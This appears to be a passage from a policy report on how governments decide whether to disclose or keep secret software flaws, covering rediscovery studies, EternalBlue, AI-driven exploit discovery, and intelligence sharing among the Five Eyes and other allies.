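According to Zero Day, the government should have produced appendices going back to 2018, but only the one for 2023 was public when Zero Day reported the count in 2025. No count for a later year appears to have followed. The law may explain some of the gaps, because the director may skip the statutory report for any year in which the charter's own annual report has already given Congress the same information. The duty to publish applies to appendices submitted with the statutory report, so a director who skipped it could argue that there was nothing to publish.

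The three figures are compatible. If the government disclosed 39 flaws in a year and that was 91 per cent of the total, it kept about four, which fits Healey's single digits. But the figures come from different years and measure different things, and 39 disclosures would fit a much larger stockpile just as well. If the government had kept 400 flaws that year, the 39 it disclosed would have been about 9 per cent of the total.

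A disclosure rate without the underlying numbers has the opposite problem. The three imaginary governments in the table could all truthfully announce a rate of 91 per cent. The third also keeps 100 flaws that it never submits for review, for example because it bought them under confidentiality agreements.

| | Government A | Government B | Government C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws reviewed | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
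| Disclosed | 91 | 910 | 91 |
| Retained after review | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| Excluded from review and kept | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Disclosure rate announced | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Share of all its flaws disclosed | 91% | 91% | 45.5% |

Government B keeps ten times as many flaws as Government A, and Government C discloses fewer than half of those it knows about. Even the complete table would not show which government puts the public in the most danger, because it gives every flaw equal weight. Government A might disclose 91 minor mistakes in obscure programs and keep nine that give access to most of the world's phones. An agency could also submit more trivial flaws to raise its disclosure rate and look generous without giving up anything useful. There is no evidence that the NSA did this, but if it had, the 91 per cent figure would not show it.

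Annual figures count each year's decisions, but the danger comes from every flaw a government still holds. An agency that retains five flaws a year and can use each for eight years ends up holding 40. This example illustrates IPCO's point about aggregate risk, but neither country publishes how many flaws it holds in total.

### Other published processes and China's reporting rule

In 2019, the Australian Signals Directorate published its principles for disclosing flaws, and Canada's Communications Security Establishment has described its Equities Management Framework. Under both policies, the default is to disclose a flaw, but the agency may keep it secret for intelligence purposes.

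Under Chinese rules that took effect on 1 September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The rules apply to companies that supply network products in China, including foreign ones. They also restrict anyone from publishing a flaw before a patch is ready, and from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

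Two days is rarely long enough to write and distribute a patch, so the ministry often learns of a flaw while customers are still exposed. Strictly, such a flaw is no longer a zero-day, because the maker knows about it, but an attacker who learns of it can still break into any machine that uses the product until the patch arrives.

The rule can serve a defensive purpose, because a government that hears early can warn hospitals and power stations and press a slow company to act. China's security agencies could also use the reports for attack if they have access to them. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced the reports' path in *Sleight of Hand* (2023), written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. They found that the industry ministry shares the reports with other bodies, including the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, which also runs hacking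 operations.

Evidence that the agencies exploit what they receive is more circumstantial. In 2022 Microsoft observed that Chinese state hackers had used more zero-days in the year after the rule took effect, and thought the rule was a likely reason. The hackers could also have found or bought those flaws themselves. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that a national database run by the Ministry of State Security usually published flaws quickly but was slower with some that Chinese hackers were exploiting, which suggests that someone checked whether a flaw was useful before warning the public.

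## What a government gains and risks by keeping a flaw secret

If the NSA keeps the router flaw secret, it may be able to write an exploit quickly and use it for years. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), examined 207 exploits that a private group of developers held between 2002 and 2016. Once the group had a usable flaw, it needed a median of 22 days to write a working exploit. On average, 6.9 years passed before the public learned of the flaw.

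A government that keeps a flaw secret risks someone else getting hold of it. They may steal the exploit, record an attack and work out how it was done, or find the flaw independently, which is called rediscovery. Researchers have mostly measured rediscovery, and the two main studies report rates that differ by a factor of more than two.

### How often other people find the same flaw

Most research on software flaws relies on flaws that somebody has already reported. The developers in RAND's study, referred to as BUSBY, had kept most of theirs secret, and Ablon and Bogart thought the collection resembled what a capable government might hold. They found that 83 of the flaws had become public by March 2016, including eight that the developers published themselves.

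Ablon and Bogart imagined an owner of secret flaws who regularly discards those that have become public. When the owner did this every 365 days, a median of 5.76 per cent of the flaws had become public since the last check. When the owner did it every 90 days, the median was 0.87 per cent.

These rates are hard to reconcile with an average life of 6.9 years. At a steady 5.76 per cent a year, the average flaw would stay secret for about 17 years. An average life of 6.9 years implies a yearly chance of 13 or 14 per cent, if the rate is steady, as Ablon and Bogart assumed when they calculated the average. The samples explain part of the gap. The average life covers only 127 exploits and leaves out, among others, those that later revisions to the software had broken. The 5.76 per cent figure is also a median, which gives little weight to bad years, and the rate varied a lot from year to year.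 That figure, the study's best known, is therefore the more reassuring of the two rates its data support.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports instead. If two unconnected people report the same flaw before the patch comes out, the maker's records may show both reports. They studied 2,679 flaws, nearly all serious, in four products and found that 12.7 per cent had at least one duplicate. The rate was 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android phones. It was only 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL, the code library that contained Heartbleed, but that figure is based on two duplicates among 57 flaws.

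In the first version of the paper, from July 2017, Herr and colleagues put the rate at 15 to 20 per cent and suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws that the US government had kept secret and others had rediscovered. They then found that Google's testing system had generated many of the Chrome duplicates, and that some people had reported the same flaw twice. In October they published the lower rate and removed the thought experiment about the NSA's stockpile, so the revised paper no longer supports the one-third claim.

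The corrected rate is still more than twice RAND's 5.76 per cent, partly because the samples contain different kinds of flaw. BUSBY selected flaws it could turn into working exploits, whereas the duplicate reports include many that an attacker might struggle to use. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for finding bugs, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9 per cent of its most severe flaws but 28.1 per cent of those one grade lower. If the most useful flaws are also the hardest to find, those an intelligence agency holds should be rediscovered less often than those on a browser's bug list.

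The people searching were different too. Many bug hunters examine Chrome, often with similar automated tools, and companies pay them for what they report. RAND compared one private group with everyone who published, and that group may have searched in places that bug hunters neglect.

The two studies also treat time differently. People have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, so the duplicates come only from the weeks or months before it. Even so, 9.5 per cent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 per cent of the Android flaws had a duplicate within three months, compared with less than 1 per cent in RAND's 90-day figure. The records also miss some duplicates. OpenSSL's list credits only one of the two teams that found Heartbleed within days of each other.

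Neither study measured the number that matters most to a government, which is how often a foreign service finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that critics of secrecy worry mainly about this case, whereas RAND counted flaws that became public. Ablon and Bogart thought the overlap between two secret collections could be higher than their figure, because rival services may use similar methods, or lower, because each needs only a few flaws for any one target.

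Even if the chance of discovery in any one year is small, the cumulative chance grows over time. If *p* is the chance that somebody finds the flaw in a given year, the chance that nobody finds it for *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that somebody finds it within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Yearly rate | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
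| 5.76% (Ablon and Bogart, median year) | 6% | 16% | 26% | 45% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, all four products) | 13% | 33% | 49% | 74% |
| 15% (low end of their first version) | 15% | 39% | 56% | 80% |
| 21.9% (Herr and colleagues, Android) | 22% | 52% | 71% | 92% |

The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and stays so, which is least realistic over long periods. If others could never find half of an agency's flaws, and each of the rest had a 25.4 per cent chance of rediscovery every year, the average rate in the first year would still be 12.7 per cent. But after ten years others would have found 47 per cent of the flaws, compared with 74 per cent in the table.

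An agency can therefore reasonably think that a flaw which has stayed secret for five years is hard to find. But the chance that others will find it can rise suddenly. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that when somebody publishes a flaw in one part of a program, others rush to search the code around it.

### EternalBlue

The best-known case of a government losing control of a flaw it had kept secret did not involve rediscovery. The NSA's EternalBlue exploit used a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It gave an attacker control of any unpatched computer they could reach, without the user clicking on anything.

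Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years, and one compared using it to fishing with dynamite. Some had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to tell Microsoft about. If their account is right, the NSA had the flaw by early 2012, when it was still the only agency reviewing the flaws it held.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Early the next year the NSA warned Microsoft about the Windows flaw that one of the stolen tools, EternalBlue, exploited. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

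WannaCry began spreading on 12 May. It encrypted a computer's files, demanded payment to unlock them, and used EternalBlue to spread to other machines. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. In England, the attack disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's hospital trusts, and the National Audit Office estimated that they cancelled some 19,000 appointments. Renault stopped production at several French plants, and ransom demands appeared on departure boards at German railway stations.

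On 27 June Russian military intelligence attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, a data-destroying program disguised as ransomware. The attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread through two leaked NSA exploits, one of them EternalBlue, and through passwords it collected, and it soon moved beyond Ukraine. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, estimated its losses at up to $300 million, and Saint-Gobain in France and Reckitt Benckiser in Britain also lost heavily. A White House assessment put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

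The NSA's secrecy was only partly to blame for this damage. WannaCry's victims had two months to install the patch before the attack, and NotPetya could use stolen passwords to spread even to patched computers. But if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, users would have had five years to update their computers, and many would have replaced them in that time.

The case also shows a gap in the rediscovery studies, because a flaw that others are unlikely to rediscover can still be stolen. None of the developers Ablon and Bogart interviewed believed a leak had ever exposed one of their flaws, but RAND published the study a month before the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue. Herr and colleagues noted that others had already found one of the five serious flaws in the leak, a rate of 20 per cent. They advised treating that figure sceptically, since nobody outside the government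 knows how the leaked flaws compare with the rest.

An agency can also lose an exploit by using it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had used versions of NSA tools against targets in Belgium and elsewhere since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools after observing an NSA attack.

### When secrecy is worth the risk

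A simple rule brings these considerations together. A government should keep a flaw for another year if

*V* > (*p* + *q*) × *H*.

Here *V* is the value of a year's exclusive use, *p* is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw during the year, *q* is the chance that the government loses it through theft or use, and *H* is the harm that would follow. *H* should include only the harm that disclosure would have prevented, and *V* only what the agency could not learn in another way. If the agency has another way into the smuggler's router, the flaw is worth little.

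Harm to allies can enter the rule through a weight, *w*:

*H* = harm at home + *w* × harm in allied countries.

Officials ignore harm to the allied ministry and its country's hospitals when *w* = 0, and count it like harm to their own when *w* = 1. The example assumes that a year's use of the router flaw is worth $10 million, an attack would do $60 million of damage in the United States and $120 million in allied countries, and the yearly chance of a leak is 2 per cent. The table gives the expected harm for one year, treating the published rediscovery rates as the chance that an attacker finds the flaw.

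| Yearly chance of rediscovery | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76% | $4.7 million | $9.3 million | $14.0 million |
| 12.7% | $8.8 million | $17.6 million | $26.5 million |

At either rate, a government that ignores its allies keeps the flaw, since the expected harm is below $10 million, and one that counts them fully discloses it. The dispute between the two studies affects the decision only for a government that gives allies partial weight. At RAND's rate, disclosure is the better choice only if allies count for at least 57 per cent as much as Americans. At the higher rate, 7 per cent is enough. The American charter does not set this weight, *w*, so two officials could both follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions.

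Officials cannot estimate these numbers with much confidence, even in hindsight. If EternalBlue caused $10 billion in harm, a 2 per cent yearly chance of theft meant an expected loss of $200 million a year. An NSA official might have thought the intelligence was worth more than that. The rule is more useful for showing which assumption a decision depends on.

Another weakness is that it treats each flaw separately. People usually rediscover flaws one at a time, but a thief who gets into the store can take all of them. An agency that keeps ten flaws in one place with a 2 per cent chance of a break-in has a 2 per cent chance of losing all ten at once, and the makers would then have to write ten patches in a hurry. This makes IPCO's concern about aggregate risk more serious.

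The rule also applies to warning only allies, which protects some of their systems but lets more people know the secret. Suppose the warning raises the chance of a leak from 2 to 3 per cent. If hospitals and small businesses, which the ally cannot warn, would bear most of the allied harm, the warning might reduce the harm abroad only from $120 million to $90 million. At RAND's rate and *w* = 1, the expected harm is then $13.1 million, and disclosure is still better. If the routers are mostly in ministries that can quietly replace them, the harm abroad might fall to $30 million and the expected total to $7.9 million. The United States could then keep the flaw and still count its allies' interests fully. So telling only allies makes most sense when a few organisations that can keep a secret would bear most of the harm.

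Published models also include the behaviour of rivals. *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) models two hostile states that use the same software. A state that finds a flaw can disclose it, which protects both states, or stockpile it without knowing whether its rival already has it. If only one state holds the flaw, that state gains 1 and its rival loses 1. Each state also loses *δ*, between 0 and 1, to criminals while the flaw remains unpatched.

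If one state expects the other to disclose everything, it does better to stockpile what it finds unless *δ* is 1, because being the only holder is worth 1 − *δ* and disclosing is worth zero. The same is true for the other state, so mutual disclosure is not stable. Two evenly matched states will both stockpile when *δ* is below one third. When it is higher, one discloses and the other benefits from the patch while keeping its own discoveries secret.

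The weaker state is readier to disclose a flaw because it is less likely to be the only holder. Under Moore and colleagues' formula, a state with a skill of 0.2 against its rival's 0.8 prefers to disclose once *δ* reaches one ninth, even if the rival stockpiles. The stronger state keeps its flaws until *δ* reaches two thirds. This is discouraging for smaller countries, which would give up flaws they could exploit for security that their stronger rivals also enjoy.

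The game has no allies, and each state gains from the other's exposure, as if *w* were negative. For an ally that is also a commercial competitor, *w* would fall somewhere between a negative value and full weight. The model also assumes that makers repair disclosed flaws instantly, which makes disclosure look more protective than it is.

Caulfield, Ioannidis and Pym (2017) modelled the American process as a choice of when to disclose, using WannaCry as a case. Officials who apply the simple rule at every review are also choosing when to disclose. A flaw worth keeping secret this year can be worth disclosing next year because the smuggler has bought a new router or because more people are searching the code.

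### How AI changes the calculation

AI affects what a government gains and risks by keeping a flaw secret. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could exploit flaws in Firefox. The browser's developers had published repairs for these flaws in its source code but had not yet sent them to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 turned such repairs into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Working from a published repair is easier than finding a flaw from scratch.

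Broader tests of hacking skill show fast progress. Lyptus Research measured the difficulty of hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert. According to The Decoder, the length of task AI models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and reached about three hours with models from early 2026. One of those models managed 10.5-hour tasks when the researchers let it process five times as much text.

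These results do not directly measure how many zero-days AI finds in products people use, but the formula gives a sense of the possible effect. If AI does five years of today's searching in one year, RAND's annual rate of 5.76 per cent rises to 26 per cent, and the 12.7 per cent from duplicate reports rises to 49 per cent. After three years, others would have found 59 per cent of the flaws at the first rate, or 87 per cent at the second.

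An agency may have better models than its adversaries, but the lead is short. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag in cyber capability at six to seven months, so the two estimates together do not show that the lag is still shrinking.

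The open models were also cheaper to run. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task at advertised prices, compared with $15.17 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks that both models solved every time. AISI cautioned that its simulated networks have no active defenders and that open models may not repeat the large jumps that the best closed models made in spring 2026.

If the NSA finds the router flaw only because it has the best closed model, it should expect others to be able to find the flaw with a free model about half a year later. The secret may last longer, because somebody still has to search that router. But the 6.9-year average comes from a period when people did the searching, so it is a poor guide to flaws that a model can find. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that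 AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought the most powerful hacking capabilities could be kept from malicious users.

The faster expiry of secrets is a reason for governments to disclose more only if attackers are the ones who find the flaws. When the router's maker finds the flaw and patches it, the agency loses its access but no hospital is harmed, so faster discovery by defenders shortens the benefit and the danger in the same proportion. In the example with allies at full weight, if attackers have a 3 per cent yearly chance of finding the flaw and the chance of a leak is 2 per cent, the expected harm is $9 million a year and keeping the flaw is just worthwhile. That comparison does not change if AI makes defenders ten times faster. If AI doubles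 the attackers' chance, the expected harm rises to $14.4 million and the government should disclose.

*V* also falls when flaws are easier to find, because an agency that can quickly find another way into the router gives up less by disclosing this flaw. This argument is weaker for hard targets. If makers use AI to remove the flaws that are easy to find, the few that remain could become more valuable.

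A flaw's short life is not in itself a reason for officials to keep it secret and use it while it lasts. If expected harm exceeds value at a steady rate over a year, it also does so over a month. Keeping the flaw makes sense when the value comes early, for example because the smuggler will receive a shipment next week. The agency could then keep it for ten days and tell the maker afterwards. Using a flaw heavily because it will soon expire is riskier, since every attack gives somebody a chance to record it.

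The Firefox test shows how easily attackers could exploit the period before users receive a patch, which gives some support to delay. But keeping the flaw secret only postpones that danger, because users will face it whenever the patch comes. Makers can shorten that period by sending users each patch as soon as they publish it.

A warning about what a model can do also loses value with time. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a window in which defenders can act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. If the window is four to seven months and a security clearance takes three months, a partner state that relies on the warning loses 43 to 75 per cent of the time it had to act. If the report arrives after eight months, criminals may already have the capabilities it describes.

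## How allies share intelligence and when they hold it back

Whether an ally hears about the router flaw depends partly on agreements much older than the VEP. The most important is the UKUSA agreement. The United States and Britain signed it on 5 March 1946 to continue their wartime cooperation in intercepting and decoding foreign messages, according to the NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*. By the NSA's dates, they extended it to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956, which completed the Five Eyes.

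The NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955) contains the latest full text open to the public, a 1956 revision that the NSA and GCHQ had agreed informally. The campaign group Privacy International sued the US government for newer versions and obtained appendices from as late as 1961, but not the current agreement, according to its *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018). The main clauses changed little between the draft in the NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945) and the 1956 revision, so they may well have lasted, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

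Under the 1956 text, each country gives the other the products of its interception work, such as raw messages, translations and broken codes, "continuously, currently, and without request". Britain needs the United States' agreement to leave a product out. The rule for methods and techniques is looser. Either country may withhold one when its "special interests" require it, but it must notify the other and describe what it is withholding well enough, in its own judgment, to convey its significance.

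An exploit for a router is a way of collecting messages, so it would probably count as a method. The NSA could then keep it from GCHQ, but would have to tell GCHQ that it was withholding something, which the VEP charter does not require.

Countries outside the original pair had weaker rights. At the time, Australia and New Zealand worked through a joint centre in Melbourne. An annex let the centre and the NSA each withhold material from the other "at its discretion" in special circumstances, with no stated requirement to give notice.

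| Material | Recipient | How a country could withhold it under the 1956 text |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepted messages, translations and broken codes | Britain or the United States | Ask the other country and obtain its agreement |
| Methods and techniques | Britain or the United States | Notify the other country and describe what it is withholding |
| Exchanges between the NSA and the Melbourne centre | Australia and New Zealand, or the United States | Use its own discretion in special circumstances |
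| Any communications intelligence | Countries outside the Five Eyes | Refuse consent, since sharing needed both Britain's and America's approval |

Liaison officers helped enforce these promises. Each country's officers could normally enter any part of the other's agencies that produced this intelligence, except parts that held material outside the exchange. But either country could end the agreement at any time by giving notice. A draft directive in the NSA's *British - U.S. Communications Intelligence Agreement Memo* (2005) also set out policies for each country to spy on the other's citizens unilaterally, although AP's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* described the pact as a deal not to spy on one another. An agency that spied in this way would be very unlikely to share the results with the other country.

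### How one report reaches a third country

Suppose an NSA analyst writes a classified report on the router flaw so that allies can protect their routers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the rules on who abroad may read it. Its *ICD 403* favours sharing when it is "clearly in the national interest". ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* requires an identifiable benefit to the United States. The examples it gives include support for an alliance and "commensurate information or services" in return, but not the recipient's safety.

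If the report lists the British hospitals that use the router, it might count as intelligence about Britain. It would then generally need the director's approval before going to Britain, unless the two countries had produced it together or Britain had asked for it. This rule makes sense for reports on an ally's politicians, but it could delay a warning about an ally's weaknesses.

The analyst then marks the report. ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* describes the options. NOFORN bars all foreign recipients unless the agency that wrote the report consents. REL TO names the countries that may have a copy, and DISPLAY ONLY lets named countries see the report but not keep it. RELIDO leaves the decision to a disclosure official. One paragraph of the 2010 VEP policy, which the US government (2015) released in redacted form, is marked "REL USA, FVEY", so officials could show it to all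 the Five Eyes while the policy's existence was still secret from the American public.

In this example, the analyst marks the report for release to Britain and adds ORCON (originator control), which means that whoever supplies a secret decides who else may see it. ODNI's separate policy on ORCON, also titled *Application of Dissemination Controls*, allows the marking on assessments of cybersecurity vulnerabilities.

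GCHQ receives the report and thinks Germany's cybersecurity agency should see it, because German hospitals use the same router, but it must ask the NSA first. Between states, this form of originator control is called the third-party rule. In a 1961 security agreement obtained by Privacy International, Britain and the United States each promised not to release the other's secrets "to a third Government without the approval of the releasing Government".

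If an American agency made the request, the NSA would have three days to review it and would normally have to decide within seven days, or within 24 hours in an urgent case. The NSA would have to explain a refusal in writing, and the requesting agency could appeal to the Director of National Intelligence. But the policy applies to American agencies, so GCHQ cannot count on the deadlines or the appeal.

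If the NSA agrees, an American disclosure officer adds Germany to the marking. Germany then faces the same restrictions, so it is not allowed to tell France. ORCON also bars recipients from taking "investigative, operational, or legal action" without permission, so German officials might have to ask the NSA before warning the hospitals or the router's maker. To reduce this problem, the NSA can write a version that leaves out its sources and methods and release that version more widely.

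These controls discourage sharing. The Intercept's *Taking More Counterterrorism Reporting Out of ORCON Channels* (2018) reproduces a 2006 NSA newsletter, which says that an effort to avoid the ORCON marking had increased the dissemination of counterterrorism reporting by 75 per cent. But an agency that could not control its secrets might not share them at all, and control can also protect people. Privacy International cites the case of Maher Arar. Canada gave American officials inaccurate intelligence about him, and they then sent him to Syria, where he was tortured.

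Governments have also used the rule to keep secrets from their own overseers. In 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court let the government withhold a list of NSA search terms from a parliamentary inquiry, partly because the United States had not consented to its release.

### Flaws that come from an ally

Suppose GCHQ finds the router flaw, decides not to tell the maker and shares it with the NSA. Under the third-party rule, the NSA cannot tell the maker without GCHQ's consent. The VEP charter lets partner agreements restrict disclosure this way, and its exception for such agreements may keep the flaw out of the ordinary review.

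It is unclear how many of the flaws that allies share escape review. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) treats the exception as covering any flaw that a foreign partner discloses to the United States. The charter's public text is narrower because the exception depends on the terms of an agreement, and an ally might share a flaw without such terms. Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out in Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* that non-disclosure agreements, another source of exempt flaws, are reportedly very common.

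GCHQ may have weighed the danger to British hospitals before it shared the flaw, but if the American exception applies, the board need not weigh the danger to American hospitals. Britain likewise exempts flaws that a partner has already reviewed, so it need not weigh the danger to British hospitals from a flaw that the United States has reviewed and shared. A flaw that all five countries hold may therefore have gone through only one country's review.

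Sharing also makes the flaw more dangerous to keep. If five agencies each have an independent 2 per cent chance of losing the exploit in a year, the chance that at least one loses it is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6 per cent. In the earlier example, with RAND's rediscovery rate and allies at full weight, the expected yearly harm rises from $14.0 million to $27.7 million. The flaw is also worth more when five agencies can use it, but officials who reviewed it before it was shared may not have considered either change.

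The exception for flaws shared by allies is defensible for the same reason as the exception for brokers. If the American board could disclose flaws against GCHQ's wishes, GCHQ would probably stop sharing them, and American officials would then know about fewer weaknesses in their own systems.

### Cases in which allies withheld

In August 1946, five months after the UKUSA agreement, the United States cut Britain off from its atomic research. The two countries had pooled their work on the bomb during the war, and President Roosevelt had promised Churchill in 1944 that full collaboration would continue afterward. But the Atomic Energy Act prohibited American officials from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country, including Britain.

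One motive was fear of leaks, as British police had arrested the physicist Alan Nunn May in March 1946 for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Most members of Congress also did not know about Roosevelt's promise. American officials had already restricted the exchange in 1943, partly because they suspected that Britain wanted the research for its post-war industry.

The cutoff lasted about twelve years, though limited exchanges took place during that time. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and the two governments resumed close cooperation under an agreement of July 1958. The law still affects sharing. ODNI's criteria for releasing intelligence exclude nuclear "Restricted Data", which the United States may give to other governments only under a special agreement.

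Early in 1985, New Zealand's government refused a visit by the USS Buchanan because Washington would not say whether the destroyer carried nuclear weapons. The United States responded by reducing the intelligence it supplied to New Zealand and cancelling military exercises, partly to discourage other allies from banning nuclear-armed ships too. New Zealand remained in the Five Eyes, and the journalist Nicky Hager reported in *Secret Power* (1996) that its cooperation in signals intelligence largely continued. According to a leaked American cable, full intelligence sharing resumed in August 2009, although New Zealand never lifted its ban.

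The United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week after Presidents Trump and Zelenskyy argued on television in the Oval Office in late February 2025. The Kyiv Independent's *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms* dates the restrictions to 5 March, but Okrainec (2025), in *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine Suspension and Restoration*, gives 3 March. On 11 March, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States agreed the same day to resume military aid and intelligence sharing (Michigan Public, 2025).

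Okrainec interprets the pause as pressure on Zelenskyy to accept the ceasefire. The timing strongly supports that, as does a statement by CIA director John Ratcliffe. According to Ukrinform's *US intel chief confirms end of pause in intelligence sharing with Ukraine*, Ratcliffe confirmed the suspension on 5 March and said Washington intended to work with Ukraine to lift it. A government that had stopped sharing for fear of leaks would have had little reason to resume within days.

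Later that year European governments held back information from Washington. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they had become more selective about what they shared with the United States, citing concerns about politicised intelligence and human rights. In November CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about boats suspected of smuggling drugs in the Caribbean, because British officials thought American strikes on such boats were illegal. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, called that report false. Neither report gave an end date for the restrictions. In September 2026 the Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* described a trend of American allies seeking greater autonomy in intelligence.

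The closest case to the router is that of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported, based on an internal CIA history, that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The two agencies weakened many of its machines so that they could read customers' messages. The buyers included Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey, and the Germans were surprised that the Americans would spy on friendly governments.

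The German service left in the early 1990s because it feared exposure, and the CIA continued until 2018. For 48 years, at least one of the two governments knew about a weakness in its allies' communications and kept quiet because it was useful. Other allies benefited from the secret, as when the United States gave Britain intelligence from Argentina's Crypto machines during the 1982 Falklands War. The agencies had created the weakness themselves, so the case shows how much officials valued such access but is weak evidence of how an equities board would rule on a flaw that officials had discovered.

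### Cases in which governments gave warning

Allies also share a great deal of intelligence that they could withhold. In May 2023 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries jointly described how Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, was hiding in American infrastructure networks, and explained how organisations could look for it. The joint warning about AI in June 2026 was another example. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States spent months giving its allies detailed intelligence about the plan, even though some of them doubted it.

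Such warnings usually concern what an adversary is doing. The agencies may risk exposing a source, but they don't give up a tool of their own, so *V* in the earlier rule is small. Joint advisories are therefore good evidence that allies share knowledge of attacks, but weaker evidence that they would share a flaw one of them is using. Britain's disclosure of BlueKeep to Microsoft is better evidence for that, although GCHQ may never have used the flaw.

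Governments sometimes warn other countries, even adversaries, about planned violence. The United States warned Iran before a bombing in Kerman in January 2024, according to American officials, and warned Russia before the attack on a Moscow concert hall that March. In August 2024, American intelligence helped Austria stop a plot against Taylor Swift's concerts in Vienna.

Intelligence Community Directive 191, issued in 2015, requires American intelligence agencies to give some of these warnings. An agency with credible and specific information about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone must warn the intended victim or the people responsible for protecting them, whatever the victim's nationality. The VEP charter makes no commitment to foreigners as strong as this.

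The duty has exceptions. An agency may stay silent if a warning would unduly endanger its sources, methods or operations, or if it would endanger the sources of a foreign government that supplied the information. Outsiders can rarely check how agencies use these exceptions. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, American agencies refused to confirm or deny that they had records about a duty to warn him, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2021.

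The router flaw would not trigger the duty, because a weakness that somebody might exploit is not a specific threat to a person. If the NSA learned that a gang was about to use the flaw to shut down a hospital's ventilators, the duty might apply. The analyst could then also use the emergency procedure in ODNI's *ICPG 403.3*, which lets officials release intelligence to foreign recipients when a threat is imminent and report the release afterwards, within 24 hours if the emergency permits.

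### Why allies withheld, and how far the cases go

The Ukraine case is the clearest evidence that a government will withhold intelligence as leverage, because the United States stopped sharing during a dispute and resumed when Ukraine accepted the American proposal. The New Zealand case also supports this, but it shows that leverage can fail. Ukraine was at war and depended on American intelligence, while New Zealand was not under attack and had other allies who kept sharing with it.

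The Crypto AG case shows that a state can put exploiting a weakness ahead of protecting its allies for decades. EternalBlue might be a second example, but no public account establishes whether the NSA had told GCHQ about the flaw, which it used for years while British hospitals ran the vulnerable software. The case proves only that the NSA did not tell Microsoft during those years.

Fear of leaks clearly affected the atomic case. In 1950 the exposure of Klaus Fuchs, another British atomic spy, also set back talks on renewing cooperation. The evidence for commercial rivalry is thinner and comes mainly from the 1943 dispute, where security was also a concern. The UKUSA agreement does address the problem, since it prohibits either country, without the other's consent, from giving intercepted information to anyone who would exploit it commercially.

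The European cases of 2025 suggest that states also withhold intelligence because they fear what the recipient will do with it. If CNN's report is right, Britain did not want its intelligence to help the United States carry out strikes that Britain considered illegal. The third-party rule addresses the same concern, except that here Britain was worried about the ally itself.

These cases show that close allies withhold intelligence from one another, but not how often, because only some cases become public. Washington announced its pause in intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and that kind of pressure works only if the other side notices it. Governments that withhold a secret for its offensive value try to hide that they are doing so, and a leaked history revealed the Crypto AG operation after it had ended. Known cases therefore probably overstate the share of withholding that comes from disputes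 rather than from protecting useful secrets.

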